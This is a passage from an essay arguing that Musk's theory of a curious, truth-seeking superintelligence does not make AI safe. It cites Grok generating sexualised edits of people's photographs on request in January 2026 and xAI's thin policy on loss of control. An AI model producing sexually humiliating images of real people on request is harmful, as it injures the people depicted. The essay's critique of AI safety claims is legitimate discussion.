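Musk's supporters could naturally reply that he was predicting how a superintelligent AI with its own aims would treat humanity. An image editor has no such aims and only turns a photograph and a sentence into another photograph. On this view, whether it should have a filter is a question about product design, and a missing filter is no reason to abandon his theory.

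This defense of the prediction is largely right. What @grok did to photographs doesn't show that a maximally curious superintelligence would wipe people out, because an AI could in principle be careless about bikini pictures and still find humanity worth preserving.

The reply concedes more than it seems to. Musk has told people that truth-seeking is the most important thing for AI safety. If truth-seeking doesn't cover whether an AI will sexually humiliate someone on request, then "safe" means little more than "will not exterminate us". A superintelligent AI would also get requests from people who want to hurt others, and it would be far better at fulfilling them. Unlike his original theory, Musk's recent view that developers should give an AI good values and make it care about humanity would cover those requests.

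The distinction between products and superintelligence also doesn't explain why xAI's written policy omits Musk's theory. The theory addresses loss of control, and the company has had four chances to add it to the policy's section on that danger. Perhaps xAI left it out because regulators want tests and procedures, and nobody has a test for whether an AI finds people interesting. That would be a good reason to omit the theory from a compliance document, but also a good reason for people outside the company not to depend on it yet.

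The image cases are also evidence about the company that would build the superintelligence. Musk accepts that an AI might fail to adhere to its mission, and he is counting on xAI to notice and trace the fault. In January 2026, the fault was easy to see because Grok's sexual images appeared publicly under people's photographs, and xAI's first remedy was to restrict the tool to paying customers.
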